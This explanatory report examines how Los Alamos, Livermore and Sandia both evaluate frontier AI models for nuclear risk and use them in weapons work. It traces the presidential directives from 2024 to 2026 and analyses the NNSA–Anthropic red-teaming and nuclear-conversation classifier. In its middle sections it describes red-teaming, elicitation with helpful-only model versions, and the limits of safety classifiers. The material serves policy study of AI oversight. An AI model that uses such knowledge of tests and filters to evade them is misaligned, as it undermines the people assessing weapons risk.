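# US nuclear weapons laboratories as both testers and users of frontier AI models

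## The weapons laboratories and the orders that gave them two roles

Three national laboratories design and maintain US nuclear weapons: Los Alamos and Sandia, based in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. Since 2024 they have helped the government assess whether the most advanced AI models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. They also use models from the companies whose AI they help assess in their own research, in some cases for weapons science on classified computers. Both roles rest largely on directives that Presidents Biden and Trump signed between October 2024 and June 2026. Biden assigned both roles in one directive. Trump later revoked it, and the public text of its replacement retains the use of AI but omits the testing.

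### The laboratories and who runs them

Los Alamos opened in 1943 as the design laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The government added Livermore in 1952 as a second design laboratory to compete with it. Physicists at these two sites design the nuclear explosive inside each warhead. Sandia's engineers design most of the other parts, including the electronics, the power sources and the systems that arm and fire the weapon.

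All three belong to the Department of Energy (DOE), a cabinet department with 17 national laboratories, most of which do civilian science. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) handles DOE's weapons work. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* describes NNSA as a semi-autonomous agency within the department. NNSA maintains the nuclear stockpile, supplies reactors for the Navy and works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and materials.

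NNSA asked Congress for $32.8 billion for fiscal year 2027, including $27.4 billion for weapons and about $2.4 billion for nonproliferation, the account that also pays for assessing AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. In April 2026, the agency's administrator described to a House subcommittee plans for Los Alamos to make at least 100 plutonium pits, the cores of warheads, by the end of 2028, and for a new building at Sandia for weapon power sources (Williams 2026, *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*).

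The United States halted explosive nuclear testing in 1992, and the laboratories then came to rely on simulation and smaller experiments to check that warheads would still work. Livermore houses El Capitan, a supercomputer that can perform 1.8 quintillion calculations a second. Because the laboratories already rely so heavily on simulation, they have an obvious use for a model that can write code and work through physics. Williams told the subcommittee that NNSA would use its computing power together with AI to speed the discovery and manufacture of new materials and weapons designs.

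The government owns the laboratories' sites and equipment, but a contractor runs each laboratory day to day under a DOE management and operating contract and employs its scientists. NNSA's own federal workforce is small by comparison, at 1,992 full-time posts in the 2027 budget request, and part of its job is to oversee the contractors. The University of California once ran both Los Alamos and Livermore, and the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a volume of the 2027 request, still includes money for the pensions of university employees who worked there. Each laboratory is also a federally funded research and development center, which gives it special duties of objectivity. So a laboratory scientist who examines an AI model for the government usually works for a contractor, at an institution whose largest customer is the weapons programme.

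### What a nuclear-risk evaluation asks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI train these models on vast amounts of text and code. The same model can then help users write a letter, develop software or work on a physics problem. Because no one has to build a separate nuclear version, a product meant for offices and students can interest weapons designers and worry nonproliferation officials.

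A nuclear-risk evaluation tests whether such a model could help someone build, obtain or misuse nuclear or radiological weapons or materials. Radiological weapons include the "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. Testers most want to measure uplift, the help a model gives beyond what a person could get from other sources. A correct answer is weak evidence of uplift if the same answer is in a university textbook. Testers often use red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful output from the model. NNSA was red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by November 2024, in a pilot due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

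Even a well-run test leaves much to judgement. A would-be bomb maker needs material as well as knowledge, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) argues that physical barriers and mature security practices reduce the AI-related risk to nuclear materials and facilities far more than they do in biology or cybersecurity. The Forum is an industry body whose members make the models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, though the point about materials is hard to dispute. It also concedes that protecting nuclear sites depends partly on keeping attackers ignorant of how guards and barriers work, and it calls determining whether frontier models could substantially increase nuclear risk "inherently difficult".

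Secrecy limits who can judge whether an AI model's answers about nuclear weapons are dangerous. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons is "restricted data", which only people with the right clearance and a need to know may see. The government treats such information as classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. If a model gives a detailed answer about weapon design, the developer's safety team can compare it with published sources, but no uncleared employee can tell whether the unpublished part is right. A cleared scientist who told them would be disclosing restricted data. The team may therefore be alarmed by an answer that is nonsense, or overlook an important step in one that seems harmless.

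Developers accept the point. A press release on Anthropic's work with NNSA, quoted in ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), called evaluating these risks "challenging for a private company acting alone".

Besides the clearance, a tester needs to know how weapons work. NNSA keeps that knowledge in its Nuclear Threat Science programme, which studies improvised devices, dirty bombs and lost or stolen foreign weapons. According to the Department of Energy's budget request, the programme maintains its expertise through partnerships with the weapons design laboratories and production plants. The skill needed to recognize a dangerous answer therefore comes largely from designing weapons, which any plan to move the testing elsewhere has to take into account.

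### Memorandum 25 assigned both roles

President Biden formalized the testing role on 24 October 2024 in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called Memorandum 25. He divided the testing of frontier models by subject. The Commerce Department's AI testing center would lead voluntary, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for the danger of models acting on their own. (The center was then the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and has been CAISSI since autumn 2026.) Biden excluded nuclear risk from the center's tests, "the assessment of which shall be led by DOE".

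DOE, acting mainly through NNSA, had 120 days to seek to develop a capability for "rapid systematic testing" of whether models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. It was to maintain facilities for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used restricted data. It was also to create and regularly update automated evaluations, build an interface for human red-teamers, and work out the technical and legal means of moving a company's model securely into a government facility.

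DOE had to use this capability to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model within 180 days, and within 30 days of NNSA receiving the model at a suitable classification level. Testers were to evaluate the model largely as it came and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning or other changes that might improve its performance. Testing modified versions matters because a determined adversary might make the same changes. DOE also had to share its results with the Commerce center within 30 days of finishing, subject to the rules on classified information.

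DOE had to send the President an assessment within 270 days and at least once a year after that. It had to include a summary of each evaluation, a recommendation on whether anything needed correcting, and a statement on whether the testing methods were adequate. The last item is unusual because it required the tester to report on the quality of its own tests. The scheme still had limits. Developers took part voluntarily, the 30-day period began only once NNSA had the model, and there was no requirement to publish the assessments.

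In the same memorandum, Biden told DOE to improve its own use of AI. He made it policy that the government "must harness powerful AI, with appropriate safeguards, to achieve national security objectives". He directed DOE and its laboratories to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned or renovated computing facilities, and where appropriate to build facilities that could harness frontier AI for science. DOE also had to revise its hiring policies to speed up responsible adoption of AI. Biden told DOE and other agencies to invest in AI technologies and encourage private investment in them, which gave the department a reason to want the industry to do well.

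In a less noticed clause, Biden made each agency, rather than the Commerce center, responsible for judging whether a model it was considering was suitable for the government's own national security use. DOE would thus assess the dangers of frontier models for the whole government while also deciding whether they were suitable for its own use. The testing provisions do not require different people to do the two jobs.

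DOE presented the roles as parts of one effort. Its announcement the next day, *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), lists seven tasks, with leading nuclear safety testing first and building facilities to harness frontier AI third. In it, Jill Hruby, then NNSA's administrator, described the government's responsibility to "evaluate its potential impacts and harness AI for nuclear and national security missions". She had reason to combine the two, since scientists who work with models every day learn what the models can do, and a tester without that experience may miss a capability. The announcement does not cover what the department would do if its interest as a user conflicted with its findings as a tester.

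### The Genesis Mission made DOE a large adopter

President Trump signed the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) on 24 November 2025, while Memorandum 25 was still in force. The order starts a national effort to apply AI to science, energy and security, which Trump compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Secretary of Energy is responsible for carrying it out within DOE and "shall establish and operate the American Science and Security Platform". This shared system joins DOE's supercomputers and scientific data with AI models and AI agents (programs that can carry out chains of research tasks).

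The order depends on outside companies. It directs the Secretary to set up ways of working with partners "possessing advanced AI, data, or computing capabilities", and to draw up standard agreements for cooperative research and for sharing data and models. The Secretary has 90 days to identify computing resources, including those available from industry partners, and 270 days to seek a first demonstration of the platform on at least one national challenge. Each year the Secretary must report to the President on measurable scientific advances and the outcomes of partnerships with companies.

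In this order, Trump gave DOE no role in testing outside models for nuclear danger. The order's rules on cybersecurity, classification and the vetting of users protect the platform and its data. In the section headed "Evaluation and Reporting", DOE evaluates only the progress of the Mission. The order did not cancel the duties in Memorandum 25, so the department now owed the President two kinds of annual report, one on what was wrong with frontier models in its field and one on how much it had achieved with AI.

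A week after the order, NNSA asked AI developers, cloud companies and universities for ideas on building and running AI on classified systems (NNSA 2025). Its stated aims were "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" and improving nonproliferation work. Reasoning models from OpenAI were already running on Venado, a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos, according to an August announcement by NNSA (2025). The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities*, another volume of the 2027 request, lists $115 million from earlier legislation "to accelerate nuclear national security missions through AI".

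The pressure to adopt AI continued in June 2026, when NNSA announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle it had developed with the help of AI on a much shorter schedule (NNSA, 2026). A week later its administrator, Brandon Williams, called for faster AI procurement under the Genesis Mission (Jamison, 2026). NNSA's staff and laboratories also assess the same class of product for nuclear risk.

### The two directives of June 2026

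Trump signed two further directives within four days. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a new government process for testing frontier models for a different danger. It calls for classified benchmarking of "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of classified networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out reading it as a licensing scheme.

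The order does not mention DOE. The agencies in charge may coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate", so they could invite NNSA to take part, but they are not required to. Because the threshold depends on cyber ability, the scheme could miss a model that is very capable in weapons physics but only modestly capable at hacking. This is less likely because capabilities tend to rise together across subjects. Even when a covered model reaches the government, the order does not instruct anyone to test it for nuclear risk.

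*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House had finalized the voluntary framework by early August. Later that month, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA was taking a key role, though its deputy director would not identify the companies taking part. The Commerce Department's pre-release tests also leave out nuclear risk. The newsletter item *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* lists their subjects as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Leaving out nuclear risk made sense while a presidential order made DOE responsible for evaluating it.

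On 5 June Trump replaced that order with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The public text does not contain the word "nuclear". DOE's main task under the memorandum is to work with other agencies and private companies, using Genesis to build "capabilities for applying AI to national security missions". Agencies with national security work are to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff "without delay". A separate clause on ending contracts with companies whose conduct conflicts with the policy gives the government another way to influence the developers.

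The testing that NSPM-11 covers is mostly of systems that agencies adopt. Trump required "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of these systems to make sure that they are secure and that they work. Whether a member of the public could use the commercial version of the same model to get closer to building a bomb is a separate question, and a model can easily pass the agency tests but do badly on a test of that risk. Even for the agency tests, NSPM-11 has the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA, acting for the Secretary of War, write the methods, and it assigns no part to DOE.

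| Directive | DOE as tester for nuclear risk | DOE as user of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum 25, 24 October 2024 | Leads the assessment, through NNSA, with deadlines and a yearly report to the President | Plans facilities for frontier AI and speeds up responsible adoption |
| Genesis Mission order, 24 November 2025 | No role assigned | Builds and runs a national AI platform with outside partners |
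| Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | No role assigned; the testing is for cyber risk, and the NSA sets the threshold | No role assigned |
| NSPM-11, 5 June 2026 | Rescinds Memorandum 25; joint red-teaming with companies is optional | Applies AI to national security missions through Genesis |

The June directives can fairly be read as a turn towards caution on cyber risk, but the public documents became less cautious on nuclear risk because they removed a detailed duty without replacing it. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, was among the observers who saw the directives as more cautious, pointing to the new review of models before release and the testing language in the memorandum.

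### What remains of the testing role

The rescission may not have ended the testing. Trump ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and if he wanted NNSA to keep testing models against restricted data, he might well put the instruction there. The memorandum also leaves intact "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". DOE's responsibility for restricted data comes from the Atomic Energy Act, so a presidential memorandum could not have removed it. The extent of the rescission is also uncertain. "Associated guidance" most naturally means the framework for government use of AI that accompanied Memorandum 25, and it may not cover NNSA's internal plans or its agreements with developers.

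One clause offers a partial substitute by requiring the Secretary of Energy and other officials to develop partnerships with willing companies to help secure advanced AI technologies. These partnerships "may include" joint red-team exercises, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reads the clause as allowing joint testing. But the clause's stated purpose is to protect the developers' technology, for example from copying by foreign rivals, so the exercises might cover nuclear misuse or leave it out entirely.

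NNSA also had other grounds for testing before Memorandum 25. *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a profile by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, quotes the agency's fiscal year 2025 budget as directing part of an increase to red-teaming a wide range of open-source and industry AI. That fiscal year began three weeks before Biden signed the memorandum. The work grew out of NNSA's counterterrorism programme, which still exists.

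In its April 2026 budget request, the latest known detailed statement from the Department of Energy (DOE), the department plans to keep experts who can make timely evaluations of the nuclear "knowledge, capabilities, and implications of frontier AI models at appropriate classification levels". The wording follows Memorandum 25 almost exactly. The request describes Nuclear Threat Science as NNSA's lead for understanding how AI is changing the threat from weapons of mass destruction, and would raise the programme's funding from $148 million to $200 million. Most of the increase would go to other work, and the request gives no separate figure for testing AI models.

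The weapons laboratories would receive a little over half of the counterterrorism and counterproliferation budget, which includes Nuclear Threat Science. Livermore would get $127 million, Los Alamos $116 million and Sandia $98 million. Williams told Congress in the same month that this programme makes "rigorous, objective technical assessments" of subjects including applications of AI.

NNSA was also trying to improve its equipment. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes a $28.4 million project, begun in December 2025, that covers wildfire monitoring and radiation assessment as well as AI. According to the project description, limited infrastructure prevented NNSA from evaluating models rapidly for nuclear security threats, although Biden had told the agency more than a year earlier to build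 a capability for rapid testing. The new infrastructure again combines the two roles, since it is meant to let NNSA "rapidly build, deploy, and rigorously test AI models".

All of these statements predate the rescission, as does the department's clearest claim to lead the testing. On its web page *AI*, which was still online in March 2026, the Department of Energy (DOE) says that it leads, through NNSA, the safety testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk "on behalf of the U.S. government". The same page promotes AI as a way to drastically cut the time needed to field a new weapon. Neither DOE nor NNSA is known to have publicly confirmed or withdrawn the claim to lead testing since 5 June 2026. Public evidence indicates that NNSA had the money, staff and intention to continue testing in spring 2026, but whether it still leads for the whole government is unknown.

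Some members of Congress want to settle the matter by statute. ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reports that a bipartisan bill requiring NNSA to set up an AI nuclear evaluation programme went to the House science committee in late July 2026. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports that Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah was promoting her own AI bill a week later. It may be the same bill. A law would be harder to undo than a presidential memorandum. It would also place the testing with NNSA again, an agency that is trying to buy and deploy the models faster.

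The two roles conflict because the laboratories best able to judge whether a frontier model is dangerous belong to an agency that wants such models for its own weapons work. A serious adverse finding could delay or complicate a tool that work now depends on. Since June 2026, the public orders have pressed DOE to use the models, and they no longer require it to test them for nuclear risk.

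## How a laboratory tests a model for nuclear risk

The best-documented nuclear-risk evaluation is NNSA's work on Anthropic's Claude models, which began in 2024. NNSA staff tested the models on a classified system and gave Anthropic general feedback. The two organizations then built a filter to detect dangerous nuclear conversations among Claude's users. Anthropic has published accuracy figures for the filter, but neither organization appears to have published test results for any of the models.

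### From a Top Secret cloud to a filter on Claude

Axios reported that the testing began in April 2024. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic dates its formal partnership with NNSA to February 2024. (A system card is a developer's description of a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards.) Anthropic and NNSA may have signed an agreement in February and started testing in April.

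Anthropic first had to put a model where people with clearances could use it. It used an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and the first model NNSA tested was Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic told Axios it believed no frontier model had run in a Top Secret environment before. Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at the company, later told WIRED that NNSA went on to test successive Claude models in its secure cloud and send feedback, according to an excerpt in Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*.

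On a classified system, cleared scientists can ask questions that they could not ask on Anthropic's commercial service, where any restricted data in a question would go to the company's computers. They can include secret details, follow up on answers that come close to the truth, and compare those answers with real design information. The government keeps the transcripts.

In its account of the project, Anthropic credits "NNSA staff" with a year of red-teaming. It credits NNSA and "DOE national laboratories" with helping to build the filter, but does not name the laboratories. Since NNSA relies on Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia for its knowledge of weapons, their scientists probably took part. There is no public information on how many were involved or in which steps.

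The tests did not always come before a model's release. Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, eight months before NNSA's pilot was due to end. For that model at least, NNSA's findings could influence later safeguards but not the initial decision to release it to the public.

After about a year, the partners moved from looking for risks to monitoring them. NNSA drew on the red-teaming to compile a list of nuclear risk indicators, meant to distinguish potentially concerning conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic. The company's policy and safeguards teams then used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories.

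NNSA and Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial conversations because NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some harmless. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which confirmed that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier based on NNSA's comments and repeated the cycle.

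Anthropic was already running the classifier on a limited amount of Claude traffic when the partners announced it on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic called it an experimental addition to its safeguards and promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar tools with NNSA.

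Most of the earlier work remains secret. Anthropic has not published the red-teamers' questions, Claude's answers or NNSA's scores for them, and much of this material is presumably classified. Anthropic receives only "high-level metrics and guidance" from NNSA. In 2024, Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests. In the 2026 system card, it says it does not publish the results.

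### What the classifier's figures show

Anthropic reported that the classifier labelled 96.2% of the synthetic prompts correctly. It detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms. Anthropic said only that the test used "hundreds" of prompts, but FedScoop reported more than 300 in *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

An accuracy of 96% on 300 prompts means 12 errors. The standard error is the square root of 0.96 × 0.04 ÷ 300, or about 1.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly plus or minus 2 points. Another batch of 300 similar prompts could easily have produced a score of 95% or 97%.

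The published percentages also show the mix of prompts. There were no false alarms, so every error was a concerning prompt that the classifier missed. Those misses were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones, which means about 73% of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) were concerning. In a set of 300, that leaves only about 80 harmless prompts.

| Measure | Published result | Approximate count, if there were 300 prompts | 95% range from sampling error |
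|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts labelled correctly | 96.2% | 12 errors in 300 | 94% to 98% |
| Concerning prompts detected | 94.8% | 12 missed out of 220 | 92% to 98% |
| Harmless prompts flagged by mistake | 0% | None out of 80 | 0% to 4% |

The range for false alarms matters most in practice, because nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 such conversations were concerning. The classifier would catch about 95 of them. If it also flagged 1% of the harmless ones, a rate that a test on 80 prompts cannot rule out, it would add about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in ten would be right. Eighty prompts are therefore too few to support Anthropic's suggestion, based on the zero false alarms in its test, that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

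The classifier produced false alarms on real traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic corrected these errors with a further step, hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together for more context. The company concluded that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that synthetic prompts do not capture well.

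Anthropic also describes an accidental blind test. Some of its red-teamers, unaware that the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts during routine work, and the classifier flagged them. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, since the red-teamers were not trying to test the classifier. But Anthropic does not report how many prompts they sent or give a detection rate for real traffic. Such a rate would be hard to measure, because someone would have to find the dangerous conversations that the classifier missed.

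The other doubts about the 96% score are more serious than sampling error. NNSA wrote the indicators, supplied the examples behind the test prompts, helped to build the tool and then validated it. If its indicators omitted some kind of dangerous conversation, the test prompts probably did too, and the omission would not lower the score. NNSA also had to leave out information too secret to share with Anthropic, so the classifier may be weakest on questions whose danger only a weapons designer would recognize. Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. In its account, Anthropic does not say whether it kept a separate set of prompts for the final score, and repeatedly adjusting a classifier against similar prompts tends to inflate its score.

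Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, has a more basic objection. She calls Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help anyone build a nuclear weapon "security theater". In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. She is right that a model cannot repeat a document it has never had access to, but it might still help by gathering scattered public facts or working out an unpublished step from published physics. NNSA's classified tests are the best existing evidence on whether Claude can do either, but their results are secret.

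Even perfect scores would not settle that dispute, because the published figures measure how well a filter recognizes a type of conversation. Khlaaf's objection is about what Claude could contribute to such a conversation.

### Where judgement enters a test

A red-team exercise produces transcripts. To turn them into a finding about risk, testers have to choose a comparison, decide how hard to press the model for dangerous information, set a threshold for concern, and write up the result for a particular audience. A tester who prefers a certain answer can favor it in any of these choices without falsifying anything. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have published how NNSA makes these choices. Anthropic describes its own tests for biological and chemical weapons in some detail, and those tests show how much a finding can depend on such choices.

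How much uplift a model seems to give depends on the baseline. Anthropic measures success against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023, the year it first published its safety policy. In a trial it reported in the February 2026 card, 20 molecular biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours to write detailed plans for novel biological work. Those using Claude Opus 4.6 scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. But Opus 4.6 gave no statistically significant advantage over its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

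A nuclear tester faces the same choice, and an unusually large open literature complicates it. The original nuclear science is 80 years old, according to the WIRED excerpt in Briefly. A model may add little to what a specialist can do with a good library, but it could help a novice with a search engine much more. A tester who compares each model only with the previous one could also miss a large rise in risk that happens in small steps.

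Elicitation, the effort and skill a tester puts into bringing out what a model can do, affects the result just as strongly. Anthropic gives its models tools and search in biology tests, rewrites prompts after failures, and where necessary uses a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse. It reports the highest score from any version. In a separate test of AI research ability, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work) as with the standard one.

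The time allowed for a task also matters. In a virology trial, people using Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors, compared with 5.6 for people using Opus 4.5 in an earlier round. But the later group had three days for the task instead of four, so the newer model may not have been any less helpful. Anthropic acknowledges this difference.

Good elicitation also takes people who know how to work with AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published that September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes a test in which the company paired biologists with specialists in language models. The strongest team of general biologists outscored one of the two teams that included experts in the subject. In another exercise, Anthropic's science fellows found that they needed their subject knowledge to frame questions that drew out useful answers. NNSA's staff have the nuclear knowledge,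 but the agency has not said how experienced its testers are with language models, or whether it received helpful-only versions of Claude. If it tested only versions that refuse dangerous requests, it would have learned more about Claude's safeguards than about its abilities.

Testers then have to decide how much help is too much, which depends partly on who might receive it. Anthropic's thresholds in February 2026 distinguished between helping people with a basic technical education and helping a moderately resourced state programme. A model's answer that would save a state weapons programme no time could still help a small group a great deal.

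Developers can change even a numerical threshold. In the virology trial, experts with doctorates planned the reconstruction of a difficult virus, and graders counted up to 18 critical failures in each plan. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important signal of growing ability. For Opus 4.6, it consulted experts and lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it considered closer to the obstacles people would meet in a real laboratory. This made the threshold harder to meet but did not affect the result, because the average of 6.6 failures was above both figures. Readers can check this only because Anthropic published both thresholds and the score.

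Fixed thresholds also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had largely saturated its automated tests for the higher level of biological risk, so it could no longer use the scores to show that a model was safely below the threshold. It relied mainly on trials with people and expert red-teaming instead. Judging by the available descriptions, NNSA's evaluation already depends heavily on experts.

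Experts can disagree widely about how much a model helps. In the September tests, two chemistry specialists judged the model's help comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert. A third scored it zero on a scale of zero to four, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. Anthropic wrote in its summary that no expert had yet scored a model at the level of a "world-leading expert". It could just as accurately have written that two chemists found the model as good as consulting a specialist, which would have left a minister or a journalist with a different impression. Anthropic printed the individual ratings next to its summary, so readers can form their own view. Recipients of NNSA's findings get a few measures and some guidance, and cannot check the wording against the underlying results.

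The last choice is who receives the result. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out its safety policy, decide which level of safeguards a model needs. On nuclear risk they have to rely on NNSA's summary. They cannot see an answer that a cleared official knows was dangerous, and that official may have no power over the product. In the February card Anthropic admits that "information access restrictions" limit its understanding of who might use its models for weapons and which abilities would help them.

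The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar difficulty across the industry. It argues that without realistic information about threats and weaknesses, developers struggle to identify paths to harm, design good tests or set meaningful thresholds. In 2025 it held workshops with a Vienna research centre on the security of civilian nuclear sites and materials, partly because that subject avoids the most secret questions about weapons. It hopes to develop tests that use no classified information. Outsiders could inspect these tests, but the tests would cover sabotage and the theft of material better than weapon design, where NNSA is most needed.

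### What developers disclose

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 still had a separate heading for nuclear risk, with one paragraph under it. In that paragraph, Anthropic states that it runs no nuclear or radiological tests itself, that NNSA evaluates its models, and that the results inform its safety measures. Anthropic does not say whether NNSA tested Opus 4.6 before the release, or at all.

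Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross its higher threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The evidence it presented was biological because, Anthropic said, it focuses on the risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics, and relies on partners for the other fields. A reader could still take the conclusion as a finding that the model was safe on nuclear weapons, even though Anthropic presented no nuclear evidence.

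The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 no longer has an entry for nuclear or radiological testing in its table of contents, and it defines Anthropic's weapons thresholds in terms of chemical and biological weapons only. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has the same emphasis. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the report introduces three kinds of catastrophic risk: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The automated research category could include some nuclear work, since Anthropic gives weapons development as an example of a field where very fast progress might threaten international security. But the category concerns AI that could replace or greatly speed up large, top-tier research teams, which is a much higher bar than giving useful advice to someone trying to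 build a bomb.

Anthropic still lists radiological and nuclear threats among the dangers it assesses in the framework for managing catastrophic risks that California requires frontier developers to publish. But nuclear risk receives less attention in the documents where the company reports results. That change followed President Trump's order early in 2026 that agencies stop working with Anthropic's technology, which *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that March. The change does not prove that NNSA stopped testing, since Anthropic may simply have decided that a paragraph with no results in it was not worth repeating.

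System cards are an imperfect check even where they contain numbers. The Centre for AI Security and Safety, at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared Anthropic's card for two earlier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce some of the strongest benchmark results. Anthropic publishes no results on nuclear risk that anyone could try to reproduce.

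Even less is public about any testing of OpenAI's models by the weapons laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in January 2025 that it had worked with OpenAI on projects that improved AI safety and "assessed reasoning capabilities of the o1 model". It gave no method, score or conclusion, and it did not describe the work as a test of nuclear risk. The assessment could have been a safety test, a check on whether the model was good enough for scientific work, or both.

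Los Alamos mentioned its assessment of an OpenAI model in passing, when it announced that it would install the company's latest reasoning models, from the same series, on Venado. The laboratory's director, Thom Mason, predicted that the new models would help it to protect national security "more successfully". The laboratory did not include the assessment's findings in the announcement.

### The government's other tests are also closed

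CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, no longer publishes reports on how safely AI systems perform. Its reports might have offered some public check because Memorandum 25 had required DOE to share its nuclear results with the center, although the center never led nuclear testing. Members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why the reports had stopped, according to an Associated Press investigation in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

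According to the same investigation, a White House office had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report to it informally. This account comes from two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that political officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the President could bring the center more prominence and money.

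CAISSI is in a weak position to resist pressure of any kind. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A new director took over in April 2026 but lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been acting director since. Even before these troubles, little of its work on individual models reached the public. Anthropic mentions in its February card that the center spent a week red-teaming Opus 4.6 for biological risk with other government partners, but doesn't give the outcome.

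The White House has said equally little about its voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which it drew up under Executive Order 14409 and finished by the 1 August 2026 deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and the thresholds for choosing models were classified. The framework itself was not classified, but the White House would not disclose its contents or say who had seen it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News.

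That gave the largest companies an advantage over everyone else who might want to know the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for publication in September, and that developers of open-source models had been largely left out of the preview. Stanciuc describes the framework as a test of hacking ability, in keeping with the order behind it. Because the framework is secret, the public cannot tell whether officials added nuclear tests or decided against them.

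The framework would exempt lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This matters for nuclear misuse because anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor it. The classifier that NNSA and Anthropic built works because Claude's conversations pass through Anthropic's systems, where the company can monitor them. For open models, a test before release is one of the few chances to find a nuclear risk while it can still be contained.

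## How the same laboratories use the developers' models

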